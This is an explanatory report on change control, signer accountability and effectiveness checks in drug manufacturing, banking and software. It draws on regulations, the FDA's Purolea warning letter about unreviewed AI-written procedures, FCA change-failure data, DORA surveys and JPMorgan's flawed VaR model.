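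In the drying example, every batch dried at 60 °C still needs its own certificate after the quality unit approves the new temperature. One condition for the certificate is that someone has evaluated the effect of any change in manufacturing and completed the extra tests. If tablets from the fifth batch start to crumble, the Qualified Person can hold back the sixth, even though the change was approved.

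The Qualified Person can delegate most of the checks behind a certification. The European Commission lists only three things that they must ensure personally: that the manufacturing licence permits the certification, that any extra duties under national law are complete, and that the certification is in the register. Trained staff or outside firms may handle another 21 points, including whether every process is still in its validated state and whether someone has assessed the latest changes. The Commission accepts that the Qualified Person has to rely on the company's quality system for these points, but wants "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". Anyone who certifies a batch must also know in detail the steps they are taking responsibility for.

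This is a sensible compromise, since nobody could recheck 21 points for every batch. But a certificate is only as reliable as the work it is based on. If a colleague wrongly recorded that the dryer's thermometer was accurate at 60 °C, the Qualified Person will probably certify the batch in good faith.

The Qualified Person also has some discretion. Suppose the dryer's thermostat sticks and one batch gets too hot. If the tablets still meet their registered specifications, the Qualified Person may consider certifying the batch after a thorough investigation and an assessment that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible.

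The directive leaves the consequences of a bad certificate mostly to national law. Member states must enforce the duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and they may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as proceedings begin. The company must provide the facilities the job needs and tell the regulator immediately if it replaces its Qualified Person unexpectedly. A company that dismissed one for refusing a batch would therefore draw the regulator's attention. However, the directive does not require the Qualified Person to be independent, and a licence holder with the right qualifications may act as his own.

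### What the new EU law changes

The European Parliament gave final approval to a reform of EU medicines law on 25 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026). The reform replaces the 2001 directive, as the law firm Bird & Bird's *EU Pharma Package* explains, but leaves the Qualified Person's core duties almost unchanged. The Council of the EU's compromise text from early 2026 keeps the certification of each batch, the register and the two ways of enforcing the duties. The qualifications move to an annex, but this brings no "real relief", according to a training provider's *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*.

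The compromise text adds that the Qualified Person must live in the Union and that a suspension applies to all the manufacturing licences concerned, so someone suspended at one company couldn't carry on at another. Some medicines will be made partly at small sites near the patient, under the control of a central site. The central site's Qualified Person must supervise and audit these sites, with periodic visits. Unusually, the text also requires the resources for this work to match the number of sites and their activity.

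When a law firm's summary on Mondaq forecast that the new rules would apply in full in late 2028, it expected formal adoption in the summer of 2026. The 2028 date may slip, and companies work under the 2001 directive until the new rules apply.

Allowing remote or retrospective certification for medicinal gases would be a smaller revision, but it could do more to change what the signature means. Regulators are considering it, according to *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?*, depending on the risks of the process and the availability of a Qualified Person. Remote certification changes little if the signer can see the same records. Retrospective certification happens after release, so the signer can start a recall but can't keep a cylinder of oxygen from reaching a hospital.

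### The American quality unit

American drug law has no counterpart to the Qualified Person. Section 211.22 of the Code of Federal Regulations gives the authority to a quality control unit, which may be any person or part of the organisation the company designates. The unit approves or rejects ingredients, packaging and finished drugs, and every procedure or specification that affects the drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. It also has authority to review production records for errors. The regulations require its staff to have education, training and experience suited to their work, but not a particular degree.

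When a department holds the authority to approve changes, a toxicologist can judge the breakdown product and a microbiologist the cleaning method, so nobody has to master both. The department can also still approve changes when someone falls ill. The drawback is that "the quality unit approved it" can mean that six people each reviewed one part and nobody reviewed the whole change.

Senior managers can still face prosecution. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court restored the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore food warehouse, under the same Act that governs drugs. Prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he had failed to do so, but not that he intended any harm. Someone who was powerless to prevent a violation has a defence.

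### The Purolea letter

The FDA's warning to Purolea, a maker of homeopathic products in Livonia, Michigan, shows how the American arrangement works when an AI system has written the documents. Investigators visited the company from 28 to 30 October 2025, and the agency set out its findings in a letter to the owner on 2 April 2026 (FDA, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026).

The owner told the investigators that she had used AI agents to write the specifications, procedures and production records so that the company would comply with FDA rules. The FDA cited the company under section 211.22(c), which covers the approval of procedures and specifications, because nobody had adequately reviewed these documents. It also cited section 211.100 for the missing process validation, which the owner said had never come up in the AI agent's output.

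Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. The FDA wrote that if the company starts again and uses AI for this kind of work, its quality unit must clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". This wording covers more than the procedures and specifications in section 211.22(c). Read literally, it includes an agent's advice in a chat window, and a company with many agents would soon have more output than its staff could read.

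Purolea had many problems that had nothing to do with AI. The investigators found insects, filth and leaves in the building, and a loading door that opened the production area directly to the outdoors. The company released products without testing them for microbes and relied on its suppliers' certificates without checking that they were reliable. Its quality unit did not make sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The company was also selling treatments for shingles and genital herpes that the FDA had never approved. A company in this state would probably have had bad procedures with or without AI.

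In *What You're Not Told by AI*, a post on the blog of the engineers' association ISPE, Hubmayr attributes the failure to automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's work less carefully when it looks complete. That may be too generous, because automation bias affects people who review something, and the FDA describes no real review at Purolea.

Hubmayr also makes a stronger point, that a well-written procedure can leave out a whole legal duty without any sign that it is missing. The FDA's remedy would not have solved this problem by itself, because the owner would still not have known about process validation after reading and signing every page. To notice the gap, a reviewer has to compare the documents with the regulations or with a list of duties compiled without the AI agent.

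### Owners, validators and auditors in banks

Bank supervisors divide the responsibility because the people who build or use a model often want it approved. The model owner is the named person at the bank accountable for the model's use and performance. Validators look for faults in the model, and internal auditors check whether the owner and the validators have done their jobs.

Validators provide effective challenge. The Federal Reserve wrote in 2011 that effective challenge depends on "a combination of incentives, competence, and influence", and the lack of any one can make it fail. Suppose a bank revises its mortgage model. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch date has little incentive to find faults. One who can't follow the default calculation lacks competence. A third may find a serious error but has no influence if the head of mortgage lending receives the report and launches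 the model anyway.

SR 11-7 stated that validators should generally not be the people who develop or use the model. But developers could do part of the validation if an independent party critically reviewed their work. The Federal Reserve judged independence by actions and outcomes as well as reporting lines.

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve asks for "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and says that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the organisation is structured. It still mentions managing conflicts of interest between developers and validators. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete, provided it considers extra controls, such as limits on the model's use.

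The change is partly one of emphasis, and the new wording has some justification, since a validator in a separate department can still approve everything without proper scrutiny. But an examiner can check an organisation chart in a few minutes, whereas judging the rigour of a review means repeating some of it. Banks that merge the two teams to save money will find the decision easier to defend than under SR 11-7. The guidance doesn't cover generative and agentic AI, and the Federal Reserve leaves each bank to work out suitable controls for them from its own risk management practices.

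In SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks that use their own models to calculate capital to give a named senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk. This person makes sure that the bank has policies, independent validation, effective challenge and enough staff, but does not approve each model. Under the wider British rules for senior managers, regulators can fine or ban an executive if the bank breaks a requirement in that person's area and the executive did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

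| | EU Qualified Person | US quality unit | US bank validators | UK senior manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they answer for | Each batch | Procedures, specifications and batches | The review of a model | The bank's whole system for managing models |
| What they need | A suitable degree and two years' experience | Suitable education, training and experience | Expertise, independence and standing | The regulator's approval for the post |
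| What they can stop | The sale of any batch | Any batch, procedure or specification | A model, if the bank gives them enough influence | A model, through the bank's policies |
| Personal consequences | Suspension and national penalties | Possible prosecution of responsible executives | None under the guidance | A fine or ban for not taking reasonable steps |

The Qualified Person has the firmest power to stop something, but uses it only after the company has made the batch. Bank validators can influence a model while developers are still building it, but their power depends on their employer.

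### What an electronic signature has to state

Most of these approvals are now electronic. Part 11 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the rules for electronic signatures on records that the FDA requires. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The company must link the signature to the record so that nobody can copy the signature onto another record by ordinary means. It must also have written policies that hold people accountable for what they do under their signatures.

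A signature's stated meaning matters most after something goes wrong. Suppose the change to the infusion pump's alarm carries three signatures, and the pump then fails to call the nurses' station. If the signatures have stated meanings, an investigator can see more than that three people signed: the engineer signed as author, a nursing specialist as reviewer of the ward study, and the head of quality as approver. The specialist never looked at the nurse-call link, and nobody had asked her to. Stated meanings can also help before the release, because the head of quality can see that no reviewer has signed for the link. If all three had signed without a meaning, each could have assumed that one of the others had checked it.

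An AI system can't give this kind of signature. Part 11 defines an electronic signature as the legally binding equivalent of an individual's handwritten one and allows only its genuine owner to use it. An engineer who lets an agent sign with her password breaks that rule even if she would have approved the change.

The role she should sign in is less clear when the AI system wrote the change. Signing as author implies that she can explain why the delay is 8 seconds. Signing as reviewer is more accurate if the log names the AI system as the author, but "reviewed" can describe anything from a glance at the summary to a day in the laboratory. The meanings in part 11 are only examples, so a company can add detail, for instance that she read the timer code and reran the blocked-tube tests. The approver then knows what she did, and she can't claim to have done more without lying.

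### When a signer only absorbs the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, supports a serious objection to relying on named signers. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over it. In her analogy, the person absorbs the blame and protects the system and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

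One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argued that a verdict of pilot error obscures the fact that automation had left them with little practice at flying this way.

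Change control could produce the same result. Suppose an engineer receives a 3,000-line AI-made change to a dose calculation on a Friday afternoon. All the tests pass, and the software will go out on Monday unless she objects. She can't read the code in time and has no tests of her own, so she signs. If a patient then gets the wrong dose, the company can show an inspector that a named person approved the change. But her signature didn't make the dose safer, and it may have made it less safe if colleagues looked less carefully because they thought she had checked.

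Defenders of named signers reply that personal liability gives the signer a reason to refuse. The production manager gains from a faster dryer and the owner gains from every batch sold, but a Qualified Person who certifies a bad batch could be out of work, so their interests are closer to the patient's. A signer can also resist a manager more easily by pointing to the law that makes the decision theirs.

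The reply is plausible, but it relies on incentives, which don't help a signer who doesn't know what to look for. Purolea's owner was accountable for everything the company sold and still shipped drugs without validation. Liability can also make people too cautious, or lead them to demand documents that protect them rather than the patient.

The law concedes part of Elish's objection. An American executive who was powerless has a defence, and so does a British one who took reasonable steps. But these defences only spare the signer after the harm. For the signature to prevent harm, the signer needs four things beforehand:

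- Competence. The signer has to know enough to notice what is missing as well as what is wrong. The EU directive is the most demanding here, but its list of subjects comes from chemistry, biology and medicine. A Qualified Person with those qualifications may be unable to judge a change to a neural network that inspects tablets, and would need help from someone who can.
- Time. Annex 16, section 211.22 and SR 26-2 set no minimum time for a review. A company can at least estimate how long a proper one takes and compare that with the hours its signers have, which becomes a serious problem when AI systems produce changes faster than people can read them.
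- Access to evidence. The signer should be able to open the raw results and order another test. Under Annex 16, audit reports and the records of the whole supply chain must be available to the Qualified Person. With an AI-made change, a summary that the system wrote is not enough.
- Power to stop release. Nothing should go out until the signer approves it, and a refusal should stand unless someone more senior overrules it in writing, under their own name. The engineer on Friday had the opposite arrangement, since her silence would have counted as consent.

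These conditions depend on one another. The engineer's power to object was of little use without time to find a reason, and a week to read the code would not help someone who can't understand it. A change board may approve nearly everything because the proposals are good, or because its members lack one of the four conditions.

If a signer lacks any of the four, the company should supply it or give the decision to someone who has them all. Until then, the engineer shouldn't sign as approver. She can record that she received the change and which parts she checked, and the software should stay where it is on Monday.

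## Checking whether the change worked

The effectiveness check, the last step in change control, is the easiest to skip. Once the dryer is running at 60 °C, the production manager has the faster line, the approvers have signed and the operators have their new instructions, so nobody needs the file for anything else.

### What regulators expect

The European Commission's Annex 15 covers the check in one sentence, paragraph 11.7. The sentence doesn't define success, and the words "where appropriate" let a company decide not to check. Q10, the international guideline on drug companies' quality systems, is more specific. In the 2009 American edition, the FDA asks companies to set criteria before the change, then confirm that it met its objectives and did not harm product quality. The quality check matters because a hotter dryer could speed up production as intended but make tablets that crumble.

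PIC/S goes further in section 5.4 of its checklist. Before closing the file, the company compares the results with the criteria it set, using statistics where it can. It also evaluates any unintended effects and monitors them for a period fixed in advance. For the dryer, the company might check moisture in the first 50 batches and track complaints about crumbling for a year, since tablets can weaken with age. It then updates its risk assessment so the next team doesn't rely on assumptions the results have disproved. *PIC/S on Change Review and Effectiveness*, a practitioner's commentary on the 2019 draft, adds that the company should wait for enough data before it judges the change and, if the change fails, go back to the old setting where appropriate.

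Drug makers also have to monitor processes that nobody has changed. The FDA calls this continued process verification in its 2011 guidance on process validation. The company keeps collecting data on its ingredients, process and finished products, preferably under a plan designed by a statistician. It samples as heavily as it did during the original validation until it knows how much the results normally vary. The company then already has the "before" figures for most effectiveness checks. But routine data may not cover what a particular change could affect, so *Effectiveness Check Strategy*, a guide for quality staff, recommends taking extra measurements for a while and still writing a separate conclusion about whether the change worked.

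Banks compare a model's outputs with what later happened, a check the Federal Reserve calls outcomes analysis. If a mortgage model predicted 200 defaults and 300 borrowers defaulted, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. Under SR 26-2, each bank sets its own threshold for acting. Banks also monitor changes in customers, products and markets, because these can make a model less accurate even if nobody has changed the model itself.

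### How many cases a check needs

Suppose 2 per cent of batches failed inspection at 50 °C, and the company wants to know whether the hotter dryer has raised the rate to 4 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed (the 5 per cent level) and wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing if the rate has doubled (80 per cent power). The number of batches it needs in each period is roughly:

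n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The middle bracket measures how much the two failure rates vary by chance, and the last bracket is the difference the company wants to detect. The company needs about 1,140 batches before the change and the same number after it.

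A factory that makes 20 batches a week would take 57 weeks to produce the second group. Many companies aim to finish the check within three months, according to *Effectiveness Check Strategy*, though the guide allows more time for rare problems. In twelve weeks the factory would make 240 batches. If the failure rate had doubled, about ten of them would fail, compared with about five in the same number of batches before the change. A check of that size would detect the doubling only about one time in four, so the manager could learn very little from a finding of "no significant difference".

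Rare harms are much harder to detect. To notice a rise from 1 in 10,000 infusions to 2 in 10,000, the pump maker would need about 235,000 infusions before the change and as many after. Its promised check covers the first 200 pumps for 60 days. That is enough to measure the change's drawback, false alarms, which should number well over a thousand if the pumps run half the time. But the reason for the change was that patients deteriorated in nine incidents in one year. If 10,000 pumps were in use, the company would expect only 0.03 such incidents among 200 pumps in 60 days, so the check would show very little about whether the change helped patients.

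The pump maker can get closer to measuring the benefit by tracking something common that comes before the harm, such as how long each blockage lasts before a nurse clears it. It should also investigate every serious incident individually, without waiting until there are enough to analyze statistically.

Changes that last only a few days may never produce enough data. If an AI system rewrites a program every three days and the program handles 200 cases a day, each version handles 600 cases, about half the number needed in the example above. A bank that revised its mortgage model every week would have made 52 versions before it had a full year of repayments on the first week's loans. It could compare the latest version with the one from a year ago, but that would test all the changes together. To test each change separately, the bank would have to make fewer of them.

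### Measuring the margin with Cpk

A company needs fewer cases if it measures how close each result came to the limit instead of counting failures. Drug makers often use a process capability index, Cpk, which is the distance from the average result to the nearer limit, divided by three standard deviations.

In the drying example, granule moisture must stay between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent. At 50 °C the average is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so Cpk is 0.5 ÷ 0.3, or 1.67. At 60 °C the average falls to 1.8 with the same spread, so Cpk falls to 0.3 ÷ 0.3, or 1.0. If the readings follow a normal curve, the share of readings outside the limits rises from less than one in a million to about 1,350 in a million. But there is an 87 per cent chance that 100 samples dried at 60 °C would all pass, so a count of failures would probably show no change.

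In *What is Process Capability?*, the US standards institute NIST looks for a Cpk of at least 1.0, which the hotter dryer only just reaches. NIST also advises taking at least 100 measurements. With 100 measurements, by NIST's formula, a result of 1.0 could still reflect a true value from about 0.85 to 1.15. The index also assumes a stable process, and a good Cpk for moisture does not rule out a toxic breakdown product.

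### When several changes land together

Suppose the factory raises the drying temperature and switches to the finer filler in the same week, and the failure rate then doubles. The cause could be the temperature, the filler, or the combination of the two. If it is the combination, reversing either change will fix the problem, and whichever team reverses its change first will conclude that its own change was the cause.

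Even a change made on its own can get credit or blame for something it didn't cause. A humid summer, for example, may slow the drying. The manager also proposed the hotter dryer after a month in which the tablet press stood idle for 11 hours. If 7 hours is normal, idle time would probably have fallen the next month even at the old temperature.

Anthropic had this problem with Claude Code, its programming assistant, in March and April 2026, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On 4 March it reduced the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. On 26 March it released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away. A bug cleared it at every later turn too, so Claude seemed forgetful. On 16 April it added an instruction to write shorter answers, which made Claude's coding worse.

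Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. At first, Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. The bug had got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers investigated the third change by removing lines from the model's instructions to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3 per cent drop. By 20 April the company had reversed or fixed all three changes.

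There are four main ways to separate the effects of changes, shown here for a factory with ten dryers:

| Remedy | At the factory | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space changes out | Raise the temperature now and switch the filler later | Useful changes wait | The weather or the ingredients may change in the meantime |
| Release in stages | Run one dryer at 60 °C, then three, then all ten | Two sets of instructions in use | The first stage may be too small to show a rare fault |
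| Hold back a comparison group | Keep five dryers at 50 °C until the check ends | Half the production goes without the benefit | One group may affect the other |
| Reverse changes one at a time | Return to 50 °C but keep the new filler | Each reversal needs its own check | Misleading when changes do harm only in combination |

Spacing out changes is simple but slow. A factory that made 20 batches a week and waited for 1,140 batches after each change would make less than one change a year.

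Software companies often release changes in stages, and call the first stage a canary. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails on 20 per cent of requests. If it receives 5 per cent of the traffic, the failure rate for the whole service is 1 per cent. This protects most users but makes the fault hard to see, so the company has to measure the old and new versions separately. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can distort each other's results.

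That advice limits how fast a company can release changes. A canary with 5 per cent of the traffic needs about 775 cases to detect a rise in the failure rate from 2 to 4 per cent, so the whole service has to handle about 15,500 cases during the test. A company that releases 20 changes a day, one after another, has 72 minutes for each and would need about 310,000 cases a day.

A pause between stages is not enough if nobody knows what to look for. CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for delivery restaurants, released changes to three regions in turn, starting with one that received a third of the traffic, and waited 60 minutes between regions. Many bad releases still reached the third region unnoticed, according to the company's *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*. Google Cloud reports that the navigation app Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, which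 is useful but leaves most of them.

A comparison group gives the best evidence that a change caused a result, because the weather and the season affect both groups alike. Using one is harder to justify when the change corrects a hazard, since some patients remain exposed to it. Banks can run the old and new models on the same applicants, but they never learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid.

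Reversing changes is most useful when a company has released several and something has gone wrong, but it becomes impractical as changes accumulate. Ten changes can be on or off in 1,024 combinations, and later changes may depend on earlier ones. A company that expects to need reversals should therefore keep its changes small and separate.

### Emergency changes and use before validation

Sometimes a company has to make a change before completing the file. If attackers are exploiting a flaw in the pump's software, an engineer may need to fix it immediately and document the change afterward. The European Commission's definition of change control covers actual changes as well as proposed ones, so the fix still needs a review.

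When making the fix, the engineer should briefly record the problem, the fix, who authorised it and the expected result, so that nobody can change the reasons later to suit the outcome. The company then sets a deadline for the full impact assessment and tests. If nobody has approved the fix by then, the company removes it, unless removing it would be more dangerous than keeping it. Without a deadline, people could easily avoid triage by calling a change an emergency.

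Restoring the previous version is often the safest emergency change because the company has already tested that version. But it is still a change, and the old version may not read data the new one has saved.

Regulators similarly let drug makers sell batches from a validation study before the study ends. The FDA expects this to be rare, and gives as examples medicines with few patients, radioactive drugs that decay too quickly to store, and medicines in short supply. Each batch must still meet its release criteria, and the company has to assess complaints quickly and deal with batches already sold if the study fails. The European Commission requires a strong benefit for the patient and wants the results for each batch available to the Qualified Person before they certify it.

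SR 26-2 makes the same allowance for a bank with an urgent business need. The Federal Reserve wants the bank to tell the people concerned about the model's limitations, and to consider closer monitoring or limits on use. For example, the bank could use a new mortgage model for only 500 loans while the old one scores the same applicants. The Federal Reserve sets no deadline for finishing the validation, so the bank should set its own. Otherwise the temporary limits may expire or loosen before the validation is finished.

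### Whether any change has ever failed

A quick way to tell whether a company's checks are a formality is to see whether any change has ever failed one. Suppose 5 per cent of the company's changes don't work. If its checks caught every failure, the chance of 100 passes in a row would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. A company with such a record may make unusually good changes, but more likely, its checks are too early, too small or too vague to fail anything. An auditor can test a check by running it on data from a period when the process was known to be faulty. If the data pass, the check can't be relied on to detect that fault.

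A few recorded failures don't prove that a system is good either, because a company may record failures only for trivial changes. The auditor also has to see what happened after each failure. When a change fails, *Effectiveness Check Strategy* suggests asking, among other things, whether the criteria were too ambitious and whether the company needs more data. Both are fair questions, but a company could also use them to turn a failure into a pass. For validation studies, the European Commission wants companies to record and investigate any result that misses its criteria, and to give a scientific justification for later changes to the criteria.

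Effectiveness checks need the same rule. If the new pumps average 2.3 false alarms per 100 hours against the promised limit of 2, the manufacturer should record the failure, restore the 20-second delay as it promised, and then propose the higher limit as a new change, even if it has good reason to think nurses can tolerate 2.3.

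## Evidence on whether the paperwork catches bad changes

A company can complete every step of change control and still release a bad change. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from computer systems at banks and insurers, because these firms make enough changes for someone to count the failures.

### A million changes in British finance

The largest dataset comes from *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), for which Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, analysed over a million changes that firms had made to their live systems in 2019. The regulator collected 18 measures from each of 23 firms, including the number of changes and resulting incidents of each type, and took full logs from four more. It also held workshops and sent questionnaires to the firms and their directors.

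| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

The totals are not quite consistent. The FCA reports 13,767 incidents caused by changes, but 1.6 per cent of a million changes would be 16,000. Its annex gives nearly 20,000, perhaps because that figure includes the four extra firms. The 1.6 per cent may also be an average of the firms' own rates. The percentages are still useful for comparing types of change.

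Only 14 per cent of the 13,767 incidents affected customers, but failed changes tended to be serious. They accounted for 7.4 per cent of customer-facing incidents and 24 per cent of the incidents that firms rated as high severity.

Triage appears to work to some extent, since changes that firms classed as major failed more than twice as often as the average. But major changes caused only about 2,600 incidents, roughly a fifth of the total. Most incidents came from changes in lower categories, which reviewers examine less closely.

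Emergency changes skip or shorten some of the usual checks, yet they failed slightly less often than other changes. One possible explanation is that the checks achieve little. The FCA offers two others: staff may not log a new incident when one is already open for the same problem, and people may take more care in an emergency.

Results were better at firms that made smaller, more frequent releases, at firms with less outdated technology, and at firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year. These are correlations among a small number of firms, and the explanations overlap. For example, modern systems make it easier to release small changes, so the systems may account for the better results. Firms that did more of their work by DevOps, in which the same people write and run the software, had a slightly higher failure rate, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

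Counting failures per change also favours small releases. Suppose a firm makes ten modifications, one of them faulty. If it releases all ten together, its failure rate is 100%. If it releases them separately, the rate is 10%, but customers still get one fault. The FCA partly allowed for this by including the severity and length of incidents in its measure of success. Small releases also have a real advantage because they are easier to reverse.

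### What a high approval rate means

Many firms send major changes to a change advisory board, a committee that approves or rejects proposed changes to computer systems. The boards in the FCA's review approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they saw, and some rejected none all year. The FCA questioned how much assurance such boards provide.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a board approves changes without scrutiny. If only 5 per cent of proposals are bad, a perfect board will approve 95 per cent. A board that rejects 5 per cent at random will have the same approval rate.

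Suppose a board reviews 100 major changes and approves 92, and 3.8 per cent of those 92, or about 3.5, later cause an incident. If all eight rejected changes would also have caused incidents, the board caught 8 out of 11.5 bad changes, or about 70 per cent. If it rejected eight at random, they would include only about 0.3 bad ones on average, and it would catch about 8 per cent. The FCA's figures don't show what was wrong with the rejected changes, so we can't use them to tell these boards apart.

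A board that rejects nothing is harder to defend, because it prevents no failures by refusing changes. Firms averaged between 2,500 and 3,000 major changes each, enough to cause around 100 incidents a year at the average failure rate.

The board may have stopped some bad changes without rejecting them. An engineer who expects hard questions may run another test before the meeting or drop a weak proposal. Members may also send a change back for more work without recording a rejection. The FCA suggests that many boards do a "flight control" job, coordinating changes so that they don't collide. A board that approves two risky releases but moves them to different weekends has still done something useful.

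A firm could test how much the meeting itself adds by letting a random half of its medium-risk changes skip the board for six months. Engineers would have to submit each change before learning which half it was in, or they might prepare the two groups differently. This comparison would not measure deterrence, because engineers would still prepare every change for the board. To measure deterrence, the firm would have to tell some teams in advance that they don't need the board's approval and compare them with similar teams that do.

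### Approval by people outside the team

DORA, a research group that Google bought in 2018, surveys software professionals. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim used these surveys to compare teams that needed approval from a manager or board outside the team with teams that didn't. Teams that needed outside approval delivered changes more slowly, released less often and took longer to recover from failures. Outside approval had no correlation with the share of changes that failed. *Accelerate* concluded that outside approval was worse than having no approval process, and recommended review by colleagues within the team, backed by automated tests.

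DORA's 2019 report again found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failures. Organisations that required outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. This figure is hard to interpret because DORA's measure of performance includes speed, and waiting for a board takes time even if the board is good at catching bad changes.

The surveys also relied on volunteers, who often responded to an online invitation, so they don't represent all companies. Respondents estimated their own failure rates by choosing from broad ranges. In 2019 the lowest range was 0 to 15 per cent, which would cover both the 1.6 and the 3.8 per cent failure rates in the FCA's review. A board could have halved its company's failure rate, from 4 per cent to 2, without moving the company into a different range.

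Some banks may also have set up boards because they had several bad failures. If those boards then brought the banks' failure rates down to the average, a survey would find no correlation between boards and failures, even though the boards worked. DORA's findings are therefore good evidence that outside approval slows companies down, but weaker evidence that it doesn't prevent failures.

### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

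In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The press called the episode the London Whale, after the size of one trader's positions. Two 2013 reports, the bank's *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* and a Senate subcommittee's 300-page staff report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, describe how a change to a risk model was reviewed and approved.

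The trades belonged to the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. JPMorgan limited the office's risk partly by value at risk, or VaR, the daily loss it expected a portfolio to exceed on only 5 trading days in 100. In January 2012 the office's portfolio helped push the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million. Executives temporarily raised the limit to $140 million while the office waited for approval of a new model, which it expected to produce a lower VaR.

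The new model went into use in late January and cut the office's reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million. That ended the breach without anyone selling a position. Over the first three months of the year, the portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion.

The developer was a mathematician who, according to the task force, had never built a VaR model before and had too little support. The model ran on spreadsheets, and staff had to copy data by hand from one to the next. The bank's Model Review Group noticed this, and also noticed that the model gave some rarely traded contracts the same price from one day to the next, which made them look less volatile than they were. The reviewers approved the model anyway, on the understanding that the office would automate the spreadsheets and correct the pricing. They asked for only limited testing against past results, and the task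 force found some evidence that they had hurried under pressure from the office.

After the losses, the group reviewed the model again and found that nobody had automated it. It also found an arithmetic error, which *The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) quotes from the task force's appendix. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it "divided by their sum instead". The sum is twice the average, so every movement came out at half its true size. A rise from 100 to 110, for example, would have come out as 4.8 per cent instead of 9.5 per cent.

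In April the bank told investors that the office's average VaR for the quarter was $67 million. In May it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million. The spreadsheet error probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the new model also used a different method. Someone would have to correct the formula and rerun the new model to find out how much each contributed.

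Kwak argues that the error went unnoticed partly because it lowered VaR. If the spreadsheet had doubled the volatility instead, VaR would have risen, the traders would have had to cut their bets, and the bank's mathematicians would have searched the model for the cause. Nobody on the trading side has a reason to look for an error that lowers VaR. Kwak admits that nobody knows how common or how large such errors are, but the argument applies to any change whose author benefits from a particular result.

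The model removed one warning, but a correct VaR might not have prevented the loss. Senate investigators found that the office broke its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and that managers often responded by raising or disregarding the limits. They might have done the same if VaR had stayed at $132 million.

The reviewers found two of the model's faults before it went into use, but they did not make their approval depend on repairs. The bank could have given the approval an expiry date and gone back to the old model automatically if the office hadn't automated the spreadsheets by then. It could also have run both models side by side and asked for an explanation of every large difference between them.

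JPMorgan Chase approved the model nine months after SR 11-7 called for effective challenge. According to the bank's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing for investors, a committee of its directors later recommended clearer expectations about the "capabilities, stature, and independence" of risk staff and more systematic reports to the board on model approvals. The bank replaced the managers responsible for the office and took back as much of their pay as its rules allowed.

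### What FDA citations count

After an inspection, FDA investigators give the company a written list of possible violations, called observations. The agency publishes yearly counts of observations by the section of the regulations they cite. For drug companies, failure to write or follow the quality unit's procedures has long been the most common observation or close to it. For device makers, the most common subject has been corrective and preventive action, which is how a company investigates problems and stops them from recurring. Observations about design changes appear regularly, but less often.

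These counts show which duties companies keep failing, so a company can use them to decide what to check before an inspection. They don't show what share of companies handle changes badly, because the FDA chooses many sites that it considers risky and the number of inspections varies from year to year. If 40 companies receive a design-change observation one year and 20 the next, companies may have improved, or the FDA may have inspected half as many. The published counts also leave out lists that investigators prepared outside the agency's electronic system.

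A count also gives every observation the same weight. The same section can cover both a missing date on an otherwise sound procedure and a process that nobody validated, as at Purolea. A well-documented mistake may not lead to an observation. A company that decides not to report a redesign, as Olympus did with its duodenoscope, can have a complete file explaining the wrong decision.

The device figures also have a break in February 2026, when the old design control section stopped applying. A fall in citations of the old section after that date does not show whether companies manage design changes better.

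### How a check becomes a routine

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often examine a company's controls instead of the work those controls are meant to govern. Checking that a review took place is easier than judging whether it was any good. Companies respond by producing what auditors can check. In some companies, staff fill in forms that have no influence on what they do, while in others they choose the option that is easiest to document.

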